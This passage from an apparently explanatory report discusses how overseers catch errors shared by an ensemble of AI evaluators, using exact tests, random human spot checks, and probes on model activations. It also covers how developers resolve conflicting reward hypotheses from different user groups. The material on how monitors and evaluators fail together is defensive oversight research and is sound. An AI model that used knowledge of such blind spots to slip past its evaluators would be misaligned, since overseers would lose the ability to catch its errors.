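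Disagreement between models also poorly predicts disagreement between people, with a rank correlation of 0.30 in Kohli's data. Kohli's judges had not learned from the preferences of particular groups, so reward hypotheses evolved on such preferences might do better. Developers could test this by recording group membership for some annotators, hiding it during training, and checking whether the hypotheses predict where the groups differ. A further experiment would have to show that overseers make better decisions when they see the separate hypotheses than when they see only the mean.

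### Finding errors that every member shares

Overseers need evidence from outside the ensemble to catch errors that its members share. The most reliable source is an exact check, such as running a program's tests or comparing a sum with its known answer. Such checks cover only part of what people care about, and they can be uninformative even where they apply. Afrin and Shihab tried one on programming problems, but the small model's programs failed every test suite, so the check could not separate better programs from worse ones.

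Fresh human labels can catch a wider range of errors, provided some go to outputs on which all members agree. In the review example, a random check of 100 of the 850 approved outputs would have a 92% chance of including at least one of the 20 bad ones. If the reviewer noticed that a bad output was full of unnecessary lists, the developers could search the other approved outputs for lists. As with held-out preferences, the labels must come from people who don't share the ensemble's bias.

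A third source is an evaluator that developers build by a different process. A model from another company may not be different enough, since the most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reading a model's judgement in a different way may not make errors independent either. Gorbett and colleagues compared models' written verdicts with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Pairs of probes accepted the same false claim 9.1% of the time, compared with 13.3% for written verdicts. The rate fell only because the probes were more accurate, and their errors were at least as strongly correlated as those of the written verdicts.

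Probes can still help reviewers find shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank the claims that both models accepted by how likely they were to be false. Among the top 10%, between 31% and 48% were false, depending on the dataset, compared with 5% to 18% of claims picked at random. The detector was much less accurate on kinds of claims it had not been trained on. A probe trained to tell true claims from false ones ranked the jointly accepted claims better than the detector. Money for oversight may therefore sometimes be better spent on one more accurate evaluator than on a more diverse ensemble.

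Afrin and Shihab recommend combining outside measures that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a separate judge, because these are less likely to fail together than two similar language models.

### Who chooses between conflicting hypotheses

Overseers can use outside evidence to determine whether an answer is correct, but not whose preferences should count for more. In this invented example, one group makes up 80% of users and another 20%, and each group has its own reward function, which scores the same three possible answers.

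| Answer | Score for the 80% | Score for the 20% | Average per user | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 4.8 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 5 |
| C | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Answer A wins a majority vote, B has the highest average score, and C wins under the rule that protects the worse-off group. Halving the smaller group's scores would not change how that group ranks the answers, but C would then have the highest average and B would win under the protective rule. Comparisons within each group cannot establish which scale is right, so whoever sets the scale and the rule is making a value judgement.

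By default, the developer decides how to resolve such conflicts, as well as which annotators to recruit and which hypotheses to keep. Some conflicts do not need a common answer. If a choice affects only the user, such as which hand a robotic assistant passes objects to, each user can choose. If it affects others, as with rules for content that many people will see, the case for involving the affected groups or a public body that answers to them is stronger.

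A diverse ensemble makes it easier to inspect how developers resolve conflicts between hypotheses, because they can record which hypotheses they overruled and which users those hypotheses seemed to represent. It also makes it easier for developers to justify a decision after the fact, since a large enough ensemble will probably contain some hypothesis that supports it. They can guard against this by publishing their rule for resolving conflicts before anyone sees which outputs it favours.
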